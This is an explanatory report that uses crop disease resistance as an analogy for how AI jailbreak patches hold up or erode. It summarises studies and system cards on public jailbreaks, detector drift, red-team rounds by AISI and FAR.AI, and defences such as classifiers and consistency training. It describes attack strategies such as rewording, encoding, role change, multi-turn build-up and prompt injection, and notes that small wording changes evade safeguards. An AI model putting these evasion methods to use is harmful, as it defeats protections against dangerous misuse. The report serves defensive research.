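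In peppers, one version of the gene *pvr2* has given durable resistance to viruses in the field, but potato virus Y rapidly overcame another version in controlled experiments. Field and experimental results are not directly comparable, but both cases involved a single gene, so no one could have predicted the difference by counting genes.

### When partial resistance erodes

Renan, a French wheat from 1989, had good resistance to Septoria leaf blotch until the late 1990s, when some strains of the fungus overcame it. Langlands-Perry, Cuenin and colleagues (2021), in *Resistance of the Wheat Cultivar 'Renan' to Septoria Leaf Blotch*, crossed Renan with a susceptible variety. They tested 236 of the resulting lines against two strains of the fungus from the same French field, only one of which could infect Renan.

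They found three stretches of DNA, or loci, that affected resistance. The locus on chromosome 7B worked against both strains, while those on chromosomes 1D and 5D were strain-specific. Two of the three lay where researchers had already mapped major resistance genes. Renan's partial resistance may therefore consist partly of gene-for-gene recognition with weaker effects, which strains can evade as they evade major genes. Even the 7B locus may not work against all strains, since the two it worked against came from one field. Renan has lost part of its protection, but its overall resistance to disease is still reasonably good.

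Barley has had similar trouble with net blotch and Rhynchosporium, which cause spots or blotches on the leaves. Resistance to both diseases depends on many genes, yet most varieties' resistance ratings have tended to fall over the years. Brown thinks this fits most of the genes being durable and some being weakly or moderately specific to certain strains. A few varieties, such as Amarena and Colibri, kept net blotch ratings above 7 for as long as they were on the list.

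Australian breeders greatly improved the quantitative resistance of oilseed rape to blackleg, a fungal disease of the stem, between 1970 and 2000. *Status and advances in mining for blackleg (Leptosphaeria maculans) quantitative resistance (QR)* (Amas, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports this progress, along with evidence that individual varieties became less resistant after their release. Both can happen if breeders add resistance faster than the fungus erodes it. A grower who looked only at the newest varieties would see steady improvement and might miss the erosion.

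Laboratory experiments show that quantitative resistance can erode greatly. In potatoes, one locus with a large effect protects against a parasitic worm, the pale cyst nematode, by turning most of the worm population male. Researchers exposed successive generations of worms to this resistance, and after eight years the worms had overcome it. Fungi and viruses have also eroded quantitative resistance in similar experiments.

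A pathogen can recover even without overcoming a resistance gene. Van den Berg and colleagues analysed 12 strains of the leaf rust fungus on five wheat varieties and found that larger lesions, or patches of infected tissue, produced more spores. They then modelled a gene that makes the fungus produce fewer spores on each square millimetre of infected leaf. The modelled fungus could not overcome the gene, but it could evolve larger lesions. As it did, the number of spores per lesion rose again, though the gene still cut production per square millimetre as much as before. The lesions also grew larger on susceptible varieties, so the fungus became more damaging to farmers who had never planted the resistant variety.

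### Does partial resistance only look durable?

The record could be misleading if farmers grew partially resistant varieties less widely, because pathogens would then have gained less by adapting to them. The wheat gene *Yr10* shows how limited planting can make resistance look lasting. Yellow rust overcame the gene soon after American farmers began growing Moro, a variety that carried it. In the UK and Australia, no commercial variety had *Yr10*, and by 1988 nobody had found a race of the fungus there that could overcome it. Someone who looked only at British or Australian data might have called the gene durable.

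However, low exposure cannot explain the main cases. Cappelle Desprez dominated British wheat growing, and *mlo* covers about half of the spring barley crop. Farmers grew the oilseed rape variety Jet Neuf extensively in Europe in the 1970s and 1980s. It had strong blackleg resistance, which probably passed to a later variety, Darmor. Researchers in several countries have since repeatedly detected the loci for this resistance.

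Slow erosion is harder to rule out, because ordinary differences in weather between seasons can hide it. *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance* simulated rust epidemics over 50 years, with resistance that was initially 50% effective against one stage of the fungus's life cycle. By the end, the resistance had lost an average of 19% to 26% of its effect, depending on the stage. Once erosion began, it proceeded at roughly 1% to 2% a year. At 2% a year, a variety grown for eight years would lose about a sixth of its resistance, which is much harder to notice than a major gene failing in two seasons.

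Two weaknesses in the UK ratings could make the erosion of resistance look smaller than it is. The compilers fix the scale by giving established control varieties set scores, so if the controls eroded as fast as everything else, the ratings would stay level while disease grew worse. Brown's rating histories also mostly include varieties that stayed on the list for at least seven or eight years, which leaves out many that failed early. However, a relative scale can't explain why wheat mildew has become hard to find in the drier parts of the UK. Fungicides are also unlikely to be the reason, because the fungus now resists most of them.

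Cowger and Brown argue that the published evidence probably understates how durable quantitative resistance is. Researchers are more likely to study and publish on a resistance that fails than on one that holds for another year.

The way researchers classify resistance may be a bigger problem than the way they measure it. They have not identified any of the genes behind the quantitative mildew resistance of British winter wheat, so they partly infer the type of resistance from how it behaves. If a strong resistance collapses, they conclude that it came from a major gene, and if it lasts, they tend to call it quantitative. This makes quantitative resistance look more durable than it is. Brown notes that the wheat variety LG Astronomer, which is rated 9 for brown rust resistance, might have either kind. Johnson pointed out that resistance from a major gene can also look partial when only a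 few of the spores in a field can overcome it, because disease then develops slowly.

These biases probably exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of resistance, but they do not explain all of it. Quantitative resistance that eroded unnoticed by 2% a year would still take decades to lose what some major genes lose in two seasons. The problem with labels also largely does not apply to the yellow rust invasion of 2011, because many varieties had established records before the new population arrived.

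### Gene number or the price of evasion?

The change a pathogen must make to evade a resistance predicts its durability better than the number of genes does. The single gene *mlo* lasted against a fungus that overcame a series of other single genes, and in Britain yellow rust overcame wheats that combined as many as four race-specific genes. Quantitative resistance does not always involve many genes either. A 2014 review, *Durable resistance*, reports substantial evidence that the inheritance of quantitative resistance is relatively simple.

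The number of genes involved is still a useful rule of thumb for how long resistance will last, because resistance from many genes usually comes from small effects, and small effects put little selection pressure on the pathogen to adapt. For the hypotheses about safeguards, this means both explanations of lasting resistance have support. *mlo* fits the idea that resistance lasts when it blocks something every attack needs, while some quantitative resistance may last because the pathogen gains little by overcoming any one part of it.

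*Durable Resistance of Crops to Disease*, an evolutionary review by Brown (2015), names as one predictor of durability that overcoming the resistance greatly reduces the pathogen's fitness. Another is that the resistance is common in natural populations, presumably because it has stayed useful there despite long exposure to the pathogen. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues mention a related proposal that even an ordinary recognition gene may last if it detects an effector essential to the pathogen. Brown warns that durability also depends on ecological processes that keep different types of pathogen in balance, and that intensive farming lacks many of these processes. He concludes that no biological, genetic or economic model of durable resistance exists.

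Breeders rarely know in advance how much overcoming a crop's resistance will weaken a pathogen, so it is hard to use this to predict how long the resistance will last. In 1984 a new race of stem rust infected an Australian wheat called Cook, and farmers quickly stopped growing the variety. The race soon became rare, even though it could infect everything that its widespread parent race could. Robert McIntosh, who described the case in the CIMMYT volume, could not tell whether the new virulence had weakened the race or the race had simply been unlucky while it was still confined to a small area.

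## What happens to jailbreaks after a safeguard is patched?

After a developer patches a safeguard, the same jailbreak may still work, often because the developer left the fix out of a later model. Attackers may also succeed with a variant, which is a reworded or otherwise altered version of the old jailbreak, or with a new family of jailbreaks that works in a different way. In wheat stem rust, the relatives of Ug99 that overcame *Sr24* and *Sr36* were like variants, while TKTTF, the race behind the Ethiopian epidemic, was more like a new family because it came from outside the Ug99 group.

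If a variant of a patched jailbreak gets through, the patch was narrow. A successful jailbreak from a new family is much weaker evidence of that, because the patch might still stop every version of the attack it was made for. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, because developers and testers publish few of the details needed to tell, since those details would also help attackers.

### Public jailbreaks in 2023

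The studies that followed jailbreaks for months mostly concern ChatGPT in 2023, and the models they tested are long out of date. But the studies cover attacks that hundreds of ordinary users wrote and shared, whereas most of the recent evidence comes from professional testers.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They combined the prompts with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI did not allow and tested the combinations on six models. Five prompts succeeded in about 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

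OpenAI eventually seems to have added a new safeguard, though it had not announced one. Shen and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and found that on the last one, released on November 6, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. That version also refused harmless questions placed inside the same jailbreak text, so the safeguard was probably reacting more to the surrounding text than to the question.

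Shen and colleagues then took the most effective prompts and changed a small share of their words:

| Share of words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

In a 400-word prompt, 5% is 20 words. The hypothesis about recognisable features predicts this result. The jailbreak needed only enough rewording for the safeguard to stop recognising the text, not a new idea. A rust fungus similarly escapes a receptor by altering one protein.

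However, the test used the prompts that had survived the update best, which still worked almost half the time without rewording. The test doesn't show that new wording would have revived the 71% that had nearly stopped working, some of which may have failed for reasons that rewording could not fix.

The researchers made these changes themselves, but real users were also revising their jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine each. Most accounts (79%) shared a jailbreak only once. A few persistent people may be enough to supply everyone else, who can copy what they post. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied over 75% of the jailbreaks in the collection, which made copying easier.

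Shen and colleagues also tested three general filters that developers could add around a model. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the attack success rate by about 9 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3 and 2 points. OpenAI's undisclosed change to GPT-3.5 evidently did far more against the public jailbreaks, though small changes in the jailbreaks' wording could weaken its effect.

### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

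In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a defence works over time if nobody updates it. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They then used the first month of data to train a detector, a classifier that decides whether to block a prompt before the model answers.

The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Plant pathologists would call this erosion rather than breakdown, because the detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks.

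But the jailbreaks in this study changed as people tried to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT and other models, not the detector, which Piet and colleagues applied to the record afterwards. The researchers assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. Johnson's objection to judging wheat by small trial plots applies here. If a company had put this detector in front of a popular model, attackers would have had a reason to look for the prompts it missed, and the miss rate would probably have risen faster.

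Piet and colleagues also limited their data to jailbreaks that people had written, that worked within one message and that could carry many different forbidden requests. They left out attacks spread over several messages, which they considered more demanding for the attacker, and text that an optimisation algorithm had generated.

Part of the time series is simulated. Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. Piet and colleagues used archived copies of the site to draw a sample for each day, favouring prompts with more net votes. Votes are only a rough guide to use, because an old prompt can keep its votes after people stop using it. Shen and colleagues, who collected 79 prompts from the same site, noted that it stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the later samples from the site show changes in the popularity of old prompts, and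 any new jailbreaks in those months came from the study's other source, a relabelled version of Shen and colleagues' own collection. The two studies are therefore not independent, and the real rate of change may differ from the one in the data.

### Retraining without new labels

Piet and colleagues also tried updating the detector every week without asking people to label any new data:

1. The detector classifies the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless queries.
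2. The researchers add those prompts to the training data and treat the detector's labels as correct.
3. They retrain the detector on the larger set and use the new version the following week.

With the detector set to block 0.1% of harmless queries, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. On a day with a million harmless queries and 1,000 jailbreaks, either detector would block about 1,000 harmless queries, but the one without retraining would miss about 40 jailbreaks and the retrained one about 3. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining every week on data that people had fully labelled.

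This can work because new jailbreaks often resemble old ones. If the detector catches most examples of a variant, retraining on them helps the next version catch more. But when the detector misses a jailbreak, it adds the prompt to the training data labeled as harmless. If it almost never catches a new family of jailbreaks, retraining would reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues say that the method works only when jailbreaks change gradually and fails on completely novel attacks.

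To find those, they built a separate system called active monitoring. It splits a suspicious prompt into the jailbreak text and the forbidden request, combines the jailbreak text with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It needs no training examples because every universal jailbreak must make a model answer harmful requests, and the system tests for that.

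With false positives at 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, while the weekly retrained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard, an existing jailbreak classifier, missed 13.1%. But active monitoring was better at catching unfamiliar attacks, including the machine-generated text that the main dataset left out. This modestly supports the hypothesis that a defence lasts longer when it acts on something all attacks need. It also suggests that such a defence can be worse than a specialised one against familiar attacks, so a developer who tested only on old jailbreaks would choose the wrong defence for detecting new families of jailbreaks.

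Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for human analysts, since it produces too many false positives to be used for retraining a classifier automatically. They kept the model fixed and updated only the detector, because retraining a large model is slow and expensive.

### The Claude Fable 5 fix

Anthropic made the same choice with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when it responded to the Amazon report by adding a new classifier. (The export controls barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in.) When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

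In the fewer than 1% of cases where the reported technique still gets past the safeguard, Anthropic says the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help a cyberattacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

In its announcement, Anthropic does not say how often the classifier blocks reworded versions of the attack or give a figure for the increase in false positives. Some increase is hard to avoid. Anthropic explains in its description of Fable 5's safeguards that security professionals legitimately develop exploits and break into systems as part of their work. They differ from attackers in who they are and whether they have permission, and a classifier often can't determine either from the request.

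Later in the summer, FAR.AI, an outside AI safety research organisation, tested Fable 5 against other attacks. It estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its cost estimates differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

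This is good evidence that Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak, but it is weak evidence about the new classifier. FAR.AI was looking for jailbreaks that reliably gave access to dangerous help. The Amazon technique had worked only on probably harmless requests within the safety margin, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the one exploit in the report. A variant of the technique could still work on requests in the safety margin without counting as a success in FAR.AI's tests.

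People also disagree about which events count as jailbreaks. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, someone separately claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed this. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and has proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

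Such a scale would help developers decide what to fix first, but it would not show whether two jailbreaks belong to the same family. Developers could sort jailbreaks by keeping old versions of their safeguards and recording which versions each new jailbreak gets past, much as Flor sorted rust races with his 18 flax lines.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has attacked the safeguards of several OpenAI models. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report released with the model, that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many steps.

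OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. It gave AISI a new version to test, but a configuration problem in that version kept AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked. People outside OpenAI therefore have little basis for saying whether even the original jailbreak stopped working. However, OpenAI says the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from other outside testing.

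OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing for the next generation of models, in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared as capable as usual on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

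By the launch on July 9, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks from these rounds, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. "Similar" suggests variants more than new families, though it could cover both, and OpenAI has not published the attacks. If the fixes had removed what the earlier jailbreaks had in common, AISI would have had less reason to expect more of the same kind. This was a forecast, but AISI had already beaten the revised safeguards in each completed round.

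AISI could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of that system's rules, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack these advantages and would probably need much longer to find the same jailbreaks. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no cheap universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks after AISI had found several within hours. FAR.AI may also have tested different attacks, and OpenAI had made its fixes by then.

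OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on the search, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. It measured the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak and no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
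| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after the fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so the drop from 83% to 10% came from the safeguards. Even before the fixes, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete only about one in eight of the tasks the model could otherwise have solved. After the fixes the attack did not work at all, but the 0% applies only to that attack. Other jailbreaks can still work, as they did in AISI's rounds, where AISI kept finding more while OpenAI was fixing the ones it knew about.

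OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of steps. If an attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each step, and each had a 90% chance of working, the chance of getting through 50 steps without a failure would be

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. A real attacker can retry a failed step, so the true chance would be higher, but each retry takes time and may attract attention. Narrow patches are more useful under these conditions than they first appear, since even a patch that only forces the attacker to keep changing methods can ruin a long task. A single universal jailbreak that works at every step avoids the problem, which is why AISI's results matter more than a long list of narrow jailbreaks would.

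Developers protect some subjects more than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI researcher says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The researcher attributes the gap to companies' investment in a small set of dangerous subjects. The record of patches in cybersecurity or biology may therefore be weak evidence of what happens to jailbreaks in other subjects.

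### Old jailbreaks on new models

A fix for one model does not automatically protect the next. OpenAI, for example, has added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. That activity differs between models, so the company has to retrain the classifiers for each one. Breeders have a similar problem when they develop a new variety, because a resistance gene from an old variety protects the new one only if they breed it in.

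FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Someone had already shared the jailbreak on social media, so DeepSeek could have known about it. FAR.AI concluded that any updates to the model's internal safeguards had failed to address it.

This was probably not a case of a patch breaking down, because DeepSeek may never have tried to fix the jailbreak. The model's weights are also public, so even if DeepSeek publishes a safer version, people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it.

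OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against each new model to check whether any work again, a practice called regression testing. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says it wanted to make sure its safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier testing. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest category for cybersecurity risk, so a returning jailbreak could have done more harm than before.

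OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Systematic variations of established attacks did not produce one either. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI made changes to stop them and continued testing.

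If the variations were broad enough, this is better than what happened to GPT-3.5 in 2023, when changing a few words was enough to restore a jailbreak. But OpenAI judged the old and new attacks by different standards. It says the old jailbreaks and their variations did not produce successful exploits on the benchmark, whereas the new ones "elicited exploit-development assistance", which is a lower standard. Some of the old jailbreaks might have elicited partial help too. OpenAI also designed the variations itself, and an outsider might have tried different ones.

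Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's account of this testing does not include a round by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards every time, so it is hard to compare the two models' safeguards as complete systems.

OpenAI did compare the models without their production classifiers, using a fixed set of attacks. The table gives the share that each model refused:

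| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The choice of attacks exaggerates the gap between Astra and the older models. Other AI models wrote these prompts specifically to jailbreak GPT models, so the older models' low scores partly reflect how OpenAI built the test. Similarly, a breeder who collected only the pathogen races that had overcome an old variety would find that most new varieties resisted them better than the old one did.

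The two older models are easier to compare with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about as many of the cybersecurity attacks as GPT-5.5 and fewer of the high-risk biology ones, even though OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards between the two releases. Most of that work went into the classifiers around the model, which this test leaves out. For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. The old jailbreaks may therefore have failed on Astra because of this broader training, and not because the earlier fixes had been general. (Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, which bears on whether training on known attacks protects against new ones.)

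### Which kind of failure is most common?

Sorting the cases by type of attack shows where the evidence is strong and where it is missing:

| Case | Same jailbreak | Variants | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Most rarely worked | Rewording restored the best ones | Not tested |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | Blocked in over 99% of cases | No published figure | FAR.AI found no cheap universal jailbreak |
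| GPT-5.5 | Fix not verified by AISI | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI worked to fix those reported | AISI expected similar ones | Unclear from the published results |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Old jailbreak still worked | No change needed | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | No successful exploits | No successful exploits | Found, then addressed |

Developers can usually stop an exact jailbreak once they know about it, so its return is mostly a sign of neglect. Results for variants are better evidence of whether a patch is narrow, but companies seldom publish them. Anthropic's 99% and OpenAI's drop from 10% to 0% are both for the original attack. OpenAI's tests on Astra are the main exception, but their results aren't broken down by earlier patch.

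New families of attack appeared both in OpenAI's search on Astra and in Piet and colleagues' tests with machine-generated text. Neither result shows how narrow the earlier defences were. The detector Piet and colleagues tested had never seen machine-generated attacks, while Astra had a set of safeguards and had been trained against several kinds of attack. A count of successful attacks also doesn't show how much harder the next family was to find than the last, which a developer needs to know.

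### How much time does a patch buy?

Even a narrow patch gives some protection until attackers find a replacement. Suppose attackers need *a* days to find a new jailbreak after each patch, and the developer then needs *p* days to discover and fix it. If this cycle repeats, attackers have a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to *p*/(*a* + *p*). For illustration:

| Time to find a jailbreak | Time to discover and fix it | Share of time that attackers have one |
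|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 14 days | 98% |
| 6 hours | 1 day | 80% |
| 14 days | 14 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 1 day | 7% |

AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and Anthropic worked on the Fable 5 fix for roughly two weeks. If attackers needed only six hours each time, they would have a working jailbreak most of the time even if each patch took only a day. Fast patching becomes much more useful once new jailbreaks are hard to find. This also helps explain why weekly retraining worked in Piet and colleagues' data, where the jailbreaks changed over months and nobody was trying to beat the detector.

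The calculation probably overstates the threat from ordinary attackers, who lack AISI's expertise and access to the safeguards, and whose accounts a developer can suspend. It may understate the threat from skilled attackers who keep their jailbreaks secret. AISI and Amazon reported what they found, so the developers could start work on a fix. A criminal group would have no reason to report its jailbreak, so *p* would also include all the time before the developer noticed the misuse.

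Barley breeders faced a slower version of this problem with major genes for mildew resistance. AI developers can replace a classifier in weeks, but a skilled attacker can look for weaknesses in the new one on the day it comes out.

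## When does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Training on known attacks protects against a new attack if the new one shares the features the defence has learned to recognise. A defence can learn different features from the same set of jailbreaks. If it learns their wording, a paraphrase gets past it. If it learns their strategy, such as hiding a request inside a story, the attacker has to find another strategy. It might also learn to recognise harmful intent however the attacker expresses it, or to ignore the request and look for harmful content in the answer. Wording is the easiest of these for an attacker to change, and harmful output is the hardest because it is what the attacker wants.

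Developers only partly control whether a defence learns to recognise an attack's strategy or a shortcut, such as its wording. If every jailbreak in the training data contains the same stock phrase, the phrase identifies the attacks as well as the strategy does, and the defence may learn only the phrase. More varied attacks make such shortcuts less reliable. Developers can also generate new attacks against the trained model, which tend to exploit whatever shortcut it has learned, and then train on those attacks.

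### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much protection a developer can get from one example of each jailbreak strategy. The models tested are long out of date, but the study is still relevant here because it compared repeated attacks with altered ones.

The attacks used six strategies. In one, a second AI model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The others place the request inside a writing or coding task, ask the target model to change its own rules, fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, build up to the request over several messages, or encode it. Each strategy also had an altered version, such as one with a different code or more examples. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind a classifier that checked incoming prompts.

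The experiment had four steps:

1. The defence received one or a few successful jailbreaks from each strategy.
2. A language model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, imitating the style of an example but asking for something else harmful.
3. The defence learned from the examples, the variants and a set of harmless queries.
4. Peng and colleagues attacked the defended models with new jailbreaks, some from the same strategies and some from the altered versions.

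They tried five defences:

| Defence | How it used the examples | Same strategy | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | A language model wrote patterns, and the system blocked any prompt that matched | Strong | Much weaker |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Further training of the input classifier | Strongest | Strongest |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier, trained on numerical summaries of prompts | Weaker | Much weaker |
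| Examples for the classifier | The input classifier saw the five most similar attacks | Weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| Added instruction | The system appended protective text to each prompt | Weaker | Sometimes better |

Given one example of each attack strategy, both the text-matching rules and the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate on those strategies more than 15-fold. A developer who tested only those attacks would have concluded that both defenses worked well. But the classifier did better on altered versions of the attacks, because it had learned something closer to the strategy, while the rules depended on the wording.

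The fine-tuned classifier cut attack success more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. Suppose that 50% of attacks succeeded beforehand. The success rates afterwards would be at most

50% / 240 ≈ 0.2% and 50% / 15 ≈ 3.3%.

Out of 1,000 attempts of each kind, about 2 repeated attacks and 33 altered ones would get through. An attacker can also try many times. If each altered attack had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 40 would succeed is 1 − 0.967^40, or about 74%. For the repeated attack, it would be about 8%. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests and strategies are easier than others, but a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of success when the success rate per attempt is low.

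Without the generated variants, the fine-tuned classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on all 1,000 variants per strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same by repeating the original example when they had no variants, so the improvement came from variety rather than volume. The text-matching rules also improved, but only by about half. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped the fine-tuned classifier somewhat and made little difference to the other defences.

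The low rate of false positives is less certain. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it refused about as many harmless queries as before, but they drew the harmless queries for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that the classifier may partly have learned to recognize that collection.

The study also leaves out two harder cases. The altered attacks came from strategies the defence had already seen, so the 15-fold figure does not apply to a new family of attacks. Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, without letting an attacker study the updated classifier. The results therefore apply better to gradual change, as in the public jailbreaks of 2023, than to deliberate adaptation.

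### Testing against a newly trained attacker

Consistency training changes the model itself and targets the intent behind a request. A safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request stated plainly, and a jailbreak works by disguising the request. Researchers therefore pair each plain request with a jailbreak version and train the model to respond to both in the same way.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two forms of this training on five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Output training teaches the model to answer the jailbreak with the same reasoning and refusal that it gave to the plain request. Activation training works on the model's internal state just before it starts to reason. It minimises

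Σ ‖*h*(jailbreak) − *h*₀(plain request)‖²,

where *h* is the activations of the model in training, *h*₀ is those of the original model, and the sum covers every layer at the last few positions before the answer. If the sum reached zero, the model would begin its answer to the jailbreak in the state that normally leads to a refusal.

Each model trained on about 100 pairs. The jailbreaks came from PAIR, a method in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request. Shah and colleagues then tested the models against a fixed set of jailbreaks and against a new attacker. They trained this attacker, a small language model, separately against each defended model, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. The attacker had 40 tries at each harmful request, and a single success counted as breaking the defence. It succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests to the undefended models.

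| Model | Output training, fixed attacks | Output training, new attacker | Activation training, fixed attacks | Activation training, new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 1% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 36% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.3% | 57% | 11.2% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0% | 15% | 1.0% | 0% |

The 40 tries make it hard to compare the fixed and new attacks directly, but we can still rank the two kinds of training within each test. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training did slightly better against the fixed attacks, but the new attacker broke the output-trained model on 15% of requests and never broke the activation-trained one. On Gemma, the two were nearly equal against the fixed attacks, and a larger gap appeared only against the new attacker.

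The zeros are open to doubt because, in one test, the new attacker missed kinds of attack that already existed. Against output training on Qwen3-1.7B, it broke only 36% of requests, even with 40 tries at each, though 51% of the fixed jailbreaks worked. It had started from PAIR examples, the same family that the defences had trained on, and may seldom have tried anything very different.

Shah and colleagues also used both kinds of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Here the results against new attackers were much worse. On Qwen3-8B with activation training, the fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time, but a new attacker with eight tries succeeded in 59% of cases. Eight independent tries at 0.7% would succeed in only

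1 − 0.993^8 ≈ 5.5%

of cases, so most of the increase came from the attacker's adaptation and not from the extra tries. For output training, the success rate went from 2.5% to 94%. On Gemma, the new attacker beat both defences in at least 96% of cases, though few of the fixed attacks had worked. This is why Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested twelve published defences in 2025, urged researchers to use attackers that adapt.

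Another experiment helps explain why activation training did better. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning that the undefended model had written while complying with a jailbreak. After activation training, every model still refused at least 98% of these jailbreaks. After output training, most models often followed the inserted reasoning. Output training seems to have made refusal depend on a particular line of reasoning, whereas activation training led the model to refuse before any reasoning began. But activation training also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 80.3% to 75.0%, while output training lowered it to 79.3%.

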